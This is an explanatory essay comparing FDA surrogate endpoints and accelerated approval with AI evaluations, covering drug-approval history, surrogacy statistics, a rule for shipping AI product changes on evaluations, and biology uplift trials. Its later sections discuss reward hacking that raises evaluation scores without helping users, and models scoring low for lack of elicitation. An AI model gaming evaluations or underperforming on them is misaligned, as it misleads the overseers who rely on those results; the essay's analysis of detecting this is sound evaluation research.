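# FDA surrogate endpoints and accelerated approval as a model for AI evaluations

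## What do the FDA's two standards for surrogate endpoints allow?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. It needs evidence that a drug helps patients, which can take years to collect for slow diseases. The agency therefore sometimes accepts a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a laboratory value or a scan, in place of the outcome patients care about, because researchers expect the surrogate to predict that outcome. If the surrogate has a proven record of predicting benefit, the FDA can grant traditional approval, the ordinary form of marketing approval. If the evidence that it predicts benefit is good but incomplete, the FDA can grant only accelerated approval, which usually requires the company to run further trials and which the agency can withdraw.

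AI developers and governments face a similar difficulty. An AI evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, but outside the situation of real concern, and the people deciding whether to release the model may have little other evidence. The FDA's rules on surrogates address this problem for drugs, setting out in unusual detail what the agency may decide from a test that only stands in for the outcome of concern.

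### Endpoints and the two classes of surrogate

A clinical endpoint, such as stroke, directly measures how a patient feels, functions or survives. Blood pressure is a surrogate endpoint, because most people with high blood pressure feel nothing, and lowering it helps them only if fewer strokes or heart attacks follow. It is one of the best surrogates. In *Expedited Program for Serious Conditions* (2024), a draft guidance for drug companies, the FDA notes that lowering blood pressure has repeatedly reduced strokes and cardiovascular disease in people with hypertension, across a wide variety of drugs.

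An intermediate clinical endpoint falls between the two. It is an effect on the patient that researchers can measure directly, before death or irreversible harm would occur. The FDA's example is a treatment for cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, a rare brain disease in boys. The agency granted accelerated approval based on survival without major disability at 24 months, and required the company to find out whether that benefit lasted.

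Congress defined two classes of surrogate endpoint in statute, and the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* reproduces the definition. A surrogate that "is known to predict clinical benefit," usually called a validated surrogate endpoint, can support traditional approval. One that "is reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" can support only accelerated approval. Many biological measures fall into neither class because too little evidence connects them to any benefit, and the FDA will not approve a drug based on them by either route.

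A measure's class applies only to a particular use. A doctor cannot judge a fever-reducing drug's effect on an infection from the fall in the patient's temperature. In its table, the FDA accepts blood pressure for hypertension drugs regardless of how they work, but it lists amyloid plaque, the protein deposits found in Alzheimer's disease, only for accelerated approval and only for one type of drug, monoclonal antibodies. It warns companies not to assume that a surrogate it accepted in one programme will be accepted in another. It also removes a surrogate from the table if further trials, called confirmatory trials, do not find the predicted benefit.

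Surrogates can also support regular approval. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology*, a news report from a society of regulatory professionals, describes a study of adult cancer drugs over two decades. Most of the approvals were regular ones that extended a drug to new uses based on a surrogate. Those approvals don't carry accelerated approval's duty to confirm the drug's benefit, so it matters a good deal which class the FDA puts a surrogate in.

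### How HIV viral load changed class

Accelerated approval began as a response to the AIDS crisis, when patients were dying while trials ran (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026, *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway*). The clearest case of a surrogate moving from the lower standard to the higher one also comes from HIV, although the FDA started with a different surrogate.

That was the CD4 count, which measures a type of immune cell that HIV destroys. Before the FDA had a formal rule, it approved didanosine, and zalcitabine in combination with the older drug zidovudine (AZT), on evidence that they raised CD4 counts. In the preamble to its *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), the agency explained why it had felt able to do so. Studies of clinical benefit were nearly complete, a federal institute was overseeing them,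 and the companies had agreed in advance to a quick withdrawal if no benefit appeared.

The FDA's advisory committee soon concluded that the agency should rescind one of the accelerated approvals, for zalcitabine combined with AZT. Pink Sheet's *ROCHEs HIVID ddC IS EQUIVALENT TO ddI AS MONOTHERAPY* reported the final results of a trial in 1,001 patients who had already taken AZT. Adding zalcitabine made no significant difference to the time before patients died or developed an AIDS-defining illness, although CD4 counts improved in a subgroup.

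Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material (RNA) in the blood, did move up. According to Relias Media's *New guidance assists HIV drug development*, the FDA's guidance on using it grew out of a 1997 advisory committee and a 1999 draft. For years the agency granted accelerated approval on 24 weeks of viral suppression and traditional approval on 48 weeks. It later came to regard viral load as validated, and BioCentury's *FDA HIV draft recommends seeking full approval* reports that companies could then apply for full approval from the outset. RAPS's *FDA finalizes HIV drug development guidance* reports that the final version, which replaced guidance from 2002, kept that advice.

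The same blood test that once supported only provisional approval now supports traditional approval, because the evidence connecting it to patients' health has grown. Even in the earlier period, though, confirmation at 48 weeks came from measuring the same surrogate for longer, not from counting deaths or illnesses.

### Accelerated approval step by step

The FDA published its accelerated approval rule on 11 December 1992. The provisions for drugs are in Subpart H of part 314 in Title 21 of the federal regulations, and parallel provisions cover biological products such as vaccines. Congress added the pathway to the drug statute in 1997 as section 506.

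*Accelerated Approval of New Drugs for Serious or Life-Threatening Illnesses* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, limits accelerated approval to drugs that treat a serious or life-threatening illness and offer patients a meaningful benefit over existing treatments. For example, a drug might work in people who cannot tolerate the available therapy. The statute also requires the FDA to consider how severe and how rare the condition is.

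The company then has to establish two things, to different standards. It must show in adequate and well-controlled clinical trials that the drug changes the surrogate, which is the FDA's ordinary standard of evidence. It must also show that a change in the surrogate is reasonably likely to bring a clinical benefit, but for this it may draw on epidemiology, knowledge of how the disease works, or experience with other treatments. A cancer drug that clearly shrinks tumours can therefore qualify even if it is uncertain whether it prolongs life, but not if the shrinkage itself is uncertain.

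One commenter on the 1992 proposal disputed that this left the standard intact, calling an unproven surrogate "no more than a hypothetical construct" and objecting that the rule would replace evidence with belief. The FDA replied that the law had never prescribed particular endpoints. The trials would have to prove an effect on the surrogate, and the label would describe it as an effect on the surrogate. That is a fair answer about the trials, but the second step, deciding whether the surrogate is reasonably likely to predict benefit, still depends on belief. The agency conceded that this decision "is inevitably a matter of judgment". It also said the judgment could be wrong because the surrogate might not cause the outcome, or because the drug might do less good and more harm than expected, in ways that only large, long trials would reveal.

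The FDA judges the size of the effect as well as the choice of measure. Eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, is meant to restore dystrophin, a muscle protein that patients lack. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that key FDA staff thought a dystrophin level of at least 10% would be reasonably likely to predict benefit. The agency granted accelerated approval in 2016 based on levels below 1%, despite sharp internal disagreement.

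Approval obliges the company to study the drug further, with due diligence, where doubt remains about the link between the surrogate and the benefit. Those studies must meet the same standard as the first ones, and in 1992 the FDA already expected that they would usually be under way at the time of approval. The company must also submit its advertising to the agency in advance. If a drug can be used safely only under restrictions, the FDA can limit distribution to particular facilities or specially trained doctors, or make it conditional on a medical procedure. These restrictions address known dangers rather than doubts about benefit, and the agency expected to use them rarely.

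The final step is withdrawal. In the regulation as it stood in 2001, the FDA could start proceedings on any of six grounds:

- a confirmatory trial fails to verify the benefit
- the company does not carry out the trial with due diligence
- the restrictions on use prove inadequate to keep patients safe
- the company breaks those restrictions
- its promotional materials are false or misleading
- other evidence indicates that the drug is not shown to be safe or effective

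The second ground lets the agency withdraw approval without waiting for proof that a drug has failed, if the company does not pursue its trial diligently. But the company could demand a hearing with an advisory committee present, which could take a long time.

### The record since 1992

Kaltenboeck and colleagues count 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. They cite an analysis of the same years in which half of accelerated approvals had converted to traditional approval, after a median of 3.2 years. The other half includes both drugs that lost their approval and drugs whose trials were still running, so it is not a failure rate.

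In 2022 the Office of Inspector General, which audits the FDA's parent department, found that 35 of 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had passed the trials' original completion date. For cancer drugs, the average time to full approval fell from 4.3 years in 1992–2013 to 2.3 years in 2014–2024, and the average time to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years to 3.2. Some of this drop may be an artefact, because the slowest cases from the later period may not have finished yet.

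Withdrawals used to be rare. *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026) reports withdrawals for 31 cancer drugs, 25 of them since 2020, and for nine other drugs. Kaltenboeck and colleagues also find 31 for cancer, but they count approved uses, which is probably better because a drug can lose one use and keep the rest. Companies gave up most of these approvals voluntarily after the FDA asked them to.

A product can convert from accelerated to full approval without a trial showing clinical benefit. Craven (2025), in *Study*, reported on research by Ian Liu of Harvard Medical School and colleagues, who followed 50 products outside cancer that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2024. Nineteen had converted, 28 still had accelerated approval and three had left the market. Of the 19 conversions, 10 were based on surrogate measures and nine on clinical outcomes. Seven of the 19 products had the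 same endpoint in the confirmatory trial as in the original one. Liu argued that nearly all confirmatory trials should measure clinical benefit, because a company with full approval has little reason to run a trial that might produce unfavorable results.

The history of viral load is a reason not to accept that argument entirely. A longer or better surrogate can be informative, and the FDA still allows for it. The evidence from cancer drugs is less reassuring. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a study of drugs that won accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017 on progression-free survival (the time before a cancer grows or the patient dies) and later converted to regular approval. One third had not been shown to help patients live longer or improve their quality of life, so conversion does not establish that a drug has either benefit. The finding does not mean that a third of the drugs were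 useless, because some of the trials were too small to detect longer survival or let patients in the comparison group switch to the new drug.

Makena became the standard example of slow withdrawal. The drug, an injection of hydroxyprogesterone caproate to prevent preterm birth, received accelerated approval in 2011, but its confirmatory trial found no benefit. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, the manufacturer contested it, and doctors could keep prescribing the drug until the agency's final decision in April 2023. Kaltenboeck and colleagues put the length of the process at 30 months. Companies have formally contested only three withdrawals. The dispute over Avastin for breast cancer lasted 11 months, and the one over the myeloma drug Pepaxto, the first case under new powers from Congress, lasted seven.

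### The 2022 reforms and the "underway" requirement

Congress amended section 506 in late 2022, after a different controversy. In June 2021 the FDA had given accelerated approval to Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, because it reduced amyloid plaque. The agency's advisers had already voted against traditional approval on the clinical evidence, and three of them resigned after the accelerated approval. Critics asked how a surrogate could justify approval when trials had measured the clinical outcome and the results had not persuaded the advisers, and a congressional investigation followed.

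The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* now requires the FDA to set the conditions for any confirmatory trial it requires by the day it approves the drug. These conditions may include enrolment targets and a completion date. The FDA may also require the trial to be underway before approval. If it decides not to require a trial, it must publish its reasons. Companies must report progress about every 180 days instead of once a year.

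Congress also changed how withdrawal works. A company now gets notice, an explanation, a meeting with the FDA's commissioner or a delegate, and a written appeal to someone who took no part in proposing the withdrawal. The public can comment. The agency has to convene an advisory committee only if the company asks for one and no committee has already advised on the issue. Pepaxto's withdrawal took seven months, which suggests that the new process is faster than the old hearing, but this is only one case.

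The power to require an early start is useful because once doctors can prescribe a drug, patients have less reason to join a trial that may randomly assign them to a placebo. A second draft guidance from the FDA, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025), proposes three conditions for calling a trial underway. The trial must have a target completion date consistent with diligent work, the company's progress and plans must make timely completion a reasonable expectation, and enrolment must have begun. If recruitment after approval looks especially hard, the FDA may require full enrolment before approval.

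Companies can sometimes meet the requirement with a single trial that yields the surrogate result early and the clinical result later. In the 2024 draft, the FDA asks these companies to keep the interim clinical results confidential so that the approval does not compromise the rest of the trial. It also advises against accelerated approval where an adequate confirmatory trial isn't feasible.

There are exceptions. A trial of a drug for an infectious disease may have to wait for an outbreak, and the FDA acknowledges that very rare diseases present their own difficulties. In September 2025 it approved Forzinity for Barth syndrome, which affects fewer than 150 living patients in the United States, although enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026.

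The FDA does not appear to have finalized either draft. Clinical Leader (2026) noted in May that the agency had not published a final version of the 2024 document, and in August Li and Wei still described its guidance on these trials as drafts. The drafts are not binding, and even final guidance would only describe how the FDA intends to use its powers. Those powers come from the statute and have been in force since Congress amended it.

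## How is a surrogate shown to predict the real outcome?

### Why correlation is not enough

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly. Doctors used to prescribe drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. Nobody had verified that it did, according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, from two Japanese heart societies. The doctors were using extra beats as a surrogate endpoint for sudden death because the two were correlated.

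The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested the practice. The double-blind study began at 27 clinical centres in June 1987, according to Veeva's copy of its registry record. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes the patients as having at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Patients first tried the drugs, and the investigators randomised only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed. By the end of March 1989, that was 1,727 of 2,309 people. The treatment had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone who was randomised.

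In April 1989 the investigators stopped two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying more often. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count for those two. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on a drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The investigators' final paper, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the causes:

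| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The investigators could not explain the excess deaths. Fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, so researchers counting only non-fatal events would also have missed the danger. The third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when excess deaths ended that part too.

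Extra beats did correlate with sudden death, possibly because a badly damaged heart causes both. If so, suppressing the beats would not repair the damage. A drug can also cause harm that the surrogate doesn't measure. Doctors could therefore use extra beats to identify patients at risk, but not to tell whether a drug would reduce that risk.

### Progression-free survival in two cancers

CAST enrolled only people who had had a heart attack, and the review *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* criticises doctors for extending its result to other heart conditions without direct evidence. Evidence in favour of a surrogate is likewise limited to the condition studied. Progression-free survival is a good example because researchers have checked it against overall survival in several cancers.

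Progression-free survival at first looked like an excellent surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer. In *Progression-free survival is a surrogate for survival in advanced colorectal cancer*, Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues (2007) compared each treatment's effects on the two measures across 10 older trials. The effects had a correlation of 0.99, or 0.74 without one influential trial. The researchers then predicted the survival results of three further trials, and the actual results fell within the predicted ranges. They also calculated that a drug would be predicted to lengthen survival if patients taking it progressed or died at no more than 77% of the rate of the other patients (a hazard ratio of 0.77 or lower).

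The relationship looked weaker in newer trials. *Individual Patient Data Analysis of Progression-Free Survival Versus Overall Survival* (Shi, de Gramont and colleagues, 2015) examined 22 colorectal cancer trials from 1997 to 2006. The squared correlation between effects on progression-free survival and effects on overall survival was 0.46 or 0.54, depending on the method. A drug now needed a hazard ratio of 0.57 or lower for progression-free survival to predict an overall survival benefit. Patients in these trials typically lived longer after their cancer progressed than before, and by then doctors could offer them several further treatments that also affected survival. Some of the decline may be illusory, though. Without the one influential trial, the correlation in the older trials was 0.74, which gives 0.55 when squared, hardly higher than in the newer trials.

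In breast cancer, nobody had established that a drug's effect on progression predicts its effect on survival. Burzykowski, Buyse and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluation of Tumor Response, Disease Control, Progression-Free Survival, and Time to Progression*, pooled data on 3,953 patients from 11 trials of chemotherapy for metastatic disease. Patients whose cancer took longer to progress tended to live longer, with a correlation of 0.69. But the correlation between the treatments' effects on progression and on survival was only 0.48, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to above 1, so the true value could be almost anything. The drugs barely changed survival in these trials, which left little effect for the surrogate to predict. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), an essay from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the surrogate as having little validity in breast cancer. These data don't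 establish that, but they give a regulator no basis for relying on it.

In February 2008, the FDA provisionally relied on delayed progression as a surrogate when it gave bevacizumab (Avastin) accelerated approval for metastatic breast cancer. In a trial called E2100, adding the drug to chemotherapy had delayed progression by 5.5 months but had not significantly improved survival, and the agency's advisers had voted 5 to 4 against approval. In *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (2010), Richard Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, reported that the delay was only between 0.9 and 2.9 months in the two confirmatory trials. None of the four breast cancer trials of the drug showed a significant gain in survival, and its side effects killed roughly one patient in a hundred.

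The confirmatory trials had still found statistically significant delays in progression, so bevacizumab would have passed if the FDA had asked only whether it improved the surrogate. But the agency had required either a delay as long as the one in E2100 or longer survival. Pazdur thought E2100's result might have been high by chance, because the researchers had stopped the trial early, after 65% of the planned events. The commissioner made the withdrawal final on 18 November 2011 (Karst, 2011, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*), but the drug kept its approvals for other cancers, including colorectal cancer.

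### Prentice's criterion and trial-level surrogacy

Statisticians have two main ways of making "predicts the outcome" precise. In 1989 Ross Prentice proposed that a surrogate is valid if the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through it. If T is the treatment a patient receives, S the surrogate and Y the outcome, the core of the criterion is:

Y ⊥ T | S

Once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must add nothing to what we know about the outcome. The treatment must also affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and the surrogate must predict the outcome. Extra heartbeats fail the first condition. Patients on encainide or flecainide died more often even though the drugs suppressed the extra beats, so knowing whether a patient took one of the drugs would have helped predict survival even if we already knew about the beats.

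The Institute for Progress calls the criterion too rigid, because treatments rarely act entirely through one measurable route. It is also hard to verify, because the treatment may also act through a route nobody has measured. Dean, Neufeld and colleagues (2026) face this problem in *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data*, where AI predictions stand in for medical outcomes. They stress that a surrogate must capture how the treatment changes the outcome, which is a much stronger requirement than being highly associated with the outcome.

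Trial-level surrogacy can be assessed without settling the question of mechanism. Researchers collect many randomised trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome. From each trial they take the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then measure how well the first predicts the second across trials. The correlations of 0.99 in colorectal cancer and 0.48 in breast cancer are trial-level correlations. The 0.69 in breast cancer was calculated across individual patients, and as Burzykowski and colleagues point out, a strong correlation across patients does not imply a strong correlation between treatment effects.

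This evidence takes a long time to assemble. The FDA's formal programme for qualifying a surrogate for use by any company requires evidence from multiple trials, according to an Institute for Progress essay. Bone density qualified as a surrogate for osteoporosis trials in December 2025, after an effort that began in 2013, although the trials already existed. The requirement does not apply to surrogates that the FDA accepted earlier by precedent. The same essay cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. The reviewers found no published analysis across trials for 22 of them, and only three had consistently strong associations with the real outcome.

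A surrogate can meet either standard and fail the other. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) proves this with two constructions. In one, every treatment works entirely through the surrogate, so Prentice's criterion holds in every trial. But a higher surrogate value improves the outcome for half the treatments and worsens it for the other half. Every treatment raises the surrogate, and the size of the rise is unrelated to which half a treatment belongs to. A new treatment's effect on the surrogate therefore predicts whether it helps no better than a coin toss.

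In the other construction, each treatment has exactly the same effect on the surrogate as on the outcome, so one effect perfectly predicts the other. But Prentice's criterion still fails, because an individual's surrogate value is a noisy measure of the treatment's effect. Even when that value is known, knowing which treatment the person received helps predict the outcome.

### Schultzberg's rule for AI products

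A paper by Mårten Schultzberg of Spotify applies trial-level surrogacy directly to AI. It deals with companies that keep changing a product built on a language model, for example by rewriting its instructions or swapping the model. A company can quickly run an AI evaluation on each change, while an A/B test, a randomised experiment on live users, takes longer. Schultzberg asks when the evaluation result alone is enough to release or reject a change.

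Each change takes the place of a clinical trial and has two true effects. The evaluation effect is how much it alters the average score on the evaluation's tasks. The outcome effect is how much it alters what the company cares about among real users, as a very large A/B test would measure it. The strength of the surrogate is the squared correlation between these effects across changes:

R² = C² / (V × W)

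Here C is the covariance of the two effects, V is the variance of the evaluation effects, and W is the variance of the outcome effects. An R² of 1 would mean that the evaluation effect determines the outcome effect, and an R² of 0 would mean that it doesn't help predict the outcome effect, at least with a straight line.

The paper's running example, which uses hypothetical numbers, is an AI customer support agent. The evaluation scores whether each reply resolves the customer's problem correctly under company policy. The outcome is whether the problem stays resolved, with no transfer to a human and no further contact within seven days. The true R² is 0.6, but random error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the measured evaluation effects and half of the variance in the measured outcome effects. A company that correlated its past results without correcting for this error would therefore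 get an R² of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. Schultzberg corrects for it by subtracting the known error variances before calculating the correlation.

The company then chooses how much risk it will accept that a released change does no good or does harm. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest measured improvement on the evaluation that keeps the risk within that limit. Schultzberg takes the term from medical statistics, where it means the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts an effect on the outcome, such as the hazard ratio of 0.57 in colorectal cancer. If both effects follow a normal distribution and tend to rise together, the formula is:

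threshold = m + (z√U − n) × A / C

- m and n are the average evaluation effect and the average outcome effect of past changes, here 0.5 and 0.05 percentage points.
- A is V plus the error variance of the new evaluation result, here 4 + 1 = 5.
- U is W − C²/A, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the evaluation result is in, here about 0.047.
- z depends on the accepted risk, and is 1.28 for a risk of 10%.

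With C at about 0.465, the threshold is 2.94 percentage points. The company releases any change that scores at least that much better and, by the mirror-image calculation, rejects any change that scores at least 3.02 points worse. It can therefore release 14% of changes and reject 6% without a live test. The other 80% still need one, even though an R² of 0.6 is higher than either estimate from the newer colorectal trials. If R² were 0.3, the threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the company could release fewer than 3% of changes on the evaluation alone.

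Running more evaluation tasks reduces random error, but not bias. Many companies use a language model as a judge to score answers, and its error rate may differ between the old and new versions. In Schultzberg's example, the judge is three percentage points less likely to recognise a good answer when it comes from the new version. This turns a real improvement of 2 points into an apparent loss of 0.25 points. To detect this bias, people have to label samples from both versions.

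The paper also applies the method to real data, although not to changes in an AI system. The Upworthy Research Archive contains experiments in which a media site randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted clicks. For 183 changes of headline, Schultzberg had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, score the headlines. The corrected R² was 0.023. Both effects were measured fairly precisely, so random error does not explain the low R². At a 10% risk, the threshold was 134 points on a scale where the largest possible improvement is 100, so every change would need a live experiment under the rule.

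The judge scored how clearly a headline told readers what they would get, while the outcome was how often they clicked. A headline can attract clicks by holding back the point, so a weak link between the two is unsurprising. The result is a useful check that the rule blocks every release when the evaluation doesn't predict the outcome. It doesn't show that AI evaluations in general predict badly, and a judge asked to predict clicks might have done better.

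### How the link disappears from view

A company that follows such a rule stops collecting the evidence behind it. In the support example, it runs live tests only on changes that score between about −3 and +3 points. It never learns what happened to users after the changes it released on the evaluation alone, and those are the decisions that could do harm. Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining live tests can show how often those releases were mistakes, because the same results in the middle range are compatible with any rate from 0% to 100%.

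This matters most when developers learn to raise the score without helping users, which AI researchers call reward hacking. Schultzberg simulated a product where, after a certain date, evaluation gains beyond 2 points made the outcome worse. Without further checks, 31% of releases had no benefit or caused harm, although the promised limit was 10%. A statistical monitor applied to the remaining live tests detected the change in only 1.7% of simulated runs.

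The remedy is a randomised audit, in which the company runs live tests on a random fraction of the changes it would have released on the evaluation alone. Because the sample is random, it represents all such releases, and the company can compare the changes' actual effects with the predicted ones. In the support example, released changes should raise the resolution rate by 0.38 percentage points on average. When the simulated company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the reward hacking in 96% of runs, typically after three or four rounds of releases. The audits need not delay a release, because the company can keep a small share of users on the old version for comparison.

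Schultzberg does not extend this argument to medicine, but it appears to apply there too. A surrogate's link to survival can weaken, as it may have done in colorectal cancer. Traditional approval does not require companies to confirm the benefit, so regulators would notice the change only if researchers kept measuring survival.

### Which past changes are comparable

The method assumes that past changes and the next one are comparable, meaning that their pairs of true effects are independent draws from the same distribution. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in the paper. The paper's stress tests vary several other assumptions, but not this one.

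A company that mixes different kinds of change can easily be misled by the correlation between an evaluation and the outcome. If one group of changes tends to do well on both and another badly on both, the combined data will show a strong correlation even when the evaluation doesn't predict the outcome within either group. In one of the paper's examples, R² is 0 in each group and 0.81 in the combined data.

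A more realistic simulation combines small rewrites of a model's instructions with replacements of the model itself. R² is 0.72 for the rewrites and 0.02 for the replacements, and the pooled figure of 0.27 is inaccurate for both. A company that applied the pooled rule to model replacements, aiming for a risk of at most 5%, would make mistakes in 10.6% of its releases. Under a rule fitted to model replacements alone, it would run a live test on every one. Schultzberg therefore advises companies to define the kinds of change before estimating anything, and never to pool data across them.

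Schultzberg gives as the extreme case the common practice of validating a benchmark by showing that its scores track quality across many different models. Those models may differ enormously in capability, and a benchmark that separates them correctly may still be useless for predicting the effect of a small change to one of them.

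## How well do AI evaluations predict what happens outside the test?

A company can use Schultzberg's rule only if it has a record of past changes that shows both the evaluation result and what happened to users. No such record exists for the most serious risks from AI, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers still evaluate models for these risks, and use the results to help decide whether to release a model.

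### Low scores as evidence of safety

In the FDA's terms, the score on such an evaluation is a surrogate endpoint for the final outcome, harm in the world. An uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with and without an AI model, resembles an intermediate clinical endpoint. The resemblance is loose because an intermediate clinical endpoint is already a benefit to the patient, such as a boy surviving a brain disease without major disability, while a novice who completes a laboratory task has not yet harmed anyone. Schultzberg applied surrogate theory to ordinary products, so extending it to dangerous capabilities is an inference.

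A drug company wants to show that its product changed the surrogate, because the change is evidence of a benefit. An AI developer testing for dangerous capabilities instead hopes for a low score, which it can use as evidence that the model won't cause harm. If a drug trial or an uplift study is too small, it will probably miss a real effect. The drug company then won't get its approval, but the AI developer can release its model despite the danger.

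*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) was an early statement of what the argument from low scores assumes. Evaluators cannot ask a model to carry out an attack, so they give it a proxy task. Failure on the proxy is reassuring only if a model that fails it is also unable to do the dangerous thing, though passing need not mean that a model is dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators might be able to justify this assumption for human misuse, if they understood the possible routes to harm as well as the attackers did. They saw no clear way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, because such systems might find a route that doesn't require the tested skill. Evaluators also have to draw out the model's best performance, because a model that does badly for lack of good prompting or tools will look safe.

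### From biology questions to the laboratory

Biology has the most complete evidence on how far results carry over from one kind of test to another. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that arise in virology experiments. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the leading model, OpenAI's o3, answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own specialities. The model outscored 94% of the virologists.

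*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments solve computer-based biology problems. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets for which expert results were available, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

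As an RCT, the study had two flaws: ten of the participants alternated between working with and without AI, and everyone knew which condition they were in. A fourfold difference is probably too large for these flaws to explain. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices could have used them more effectively. Still, the participants were answering test questions, so the study measured uplift on a surrogate.

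*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked without guidance on tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

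With only nine successes in all, the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A drug company with this result would have failed to show a benefit. For an evaluation of danger, the upper end of the interval matters most, and a success rate that could be 2.62 times as high with AI is not clearly reassuring.

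The secondary results also suggested some benefit from AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In a pooled analysis not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, describes a positive trend.

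The need for manual skill that no text can supply explains only part of the gap between the benchmark and the laboratory, according to Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026). Their paper, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, is a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. One task began with choices that participants could make entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this stage, but the reanalysis found from participants' notebooks that only 29 had made choices that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) finished the task.

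Many participants had therefore gone wrong before they reached the steps that required manual skill, and the models had often given them incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might well show a larger effect.

Nobody appears to have published a completed repeat. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a much smaller exercise. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus on paper, using either an early version of the company's Beam model or a competitor, Kimi K3. The sample was small and included one extreme result, and Reflection concluded only that neither model gives novices material help. Even that conclusion seems too strong, because a sample this small can easily miss a difference. Every participant also used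 a model, so the exercise could not show directly how much either one adds to what novices can find online. The company says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

These results don't refute using benchmarks to rule out danger. The models scored high and the laboratory trial found no clear effect, which is at worst a false alarm. Barnett and Thiergart's assumption is meant to exclude the opposite error, in which a dangerous model scores low. The biology results don't show how common that error is, because the models didn't score low.

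The more immediate problem is that AI models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks. Companies used to rule out risks partly by showing that their models did worse than experts on these tests, as Luca Righetti, a senior author of the laboratory trial, explained in a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Righetti therefore wants regular RCTs, but warns that they may underestimate what a model can do in the world. Participants may be slow to learn how to use the model, and 40% of those in the trial's AI group never uploaded an image, although pictures of an experiment might have helped the models find faults.

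### From the laboratory to an outbreak

Even a precise laboratory result would not show how much more likely a catastrophe becomes when novices get better at laboratory work. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put this question to 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The researchers asked how likely it was that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion of damage.

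The forecasters' median estimate of the risk was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when they imagined a repeat of the laboratory trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others finished the core tasks. A fivefold difference in the laboratory thus roughly doubled their estimate of the risk.

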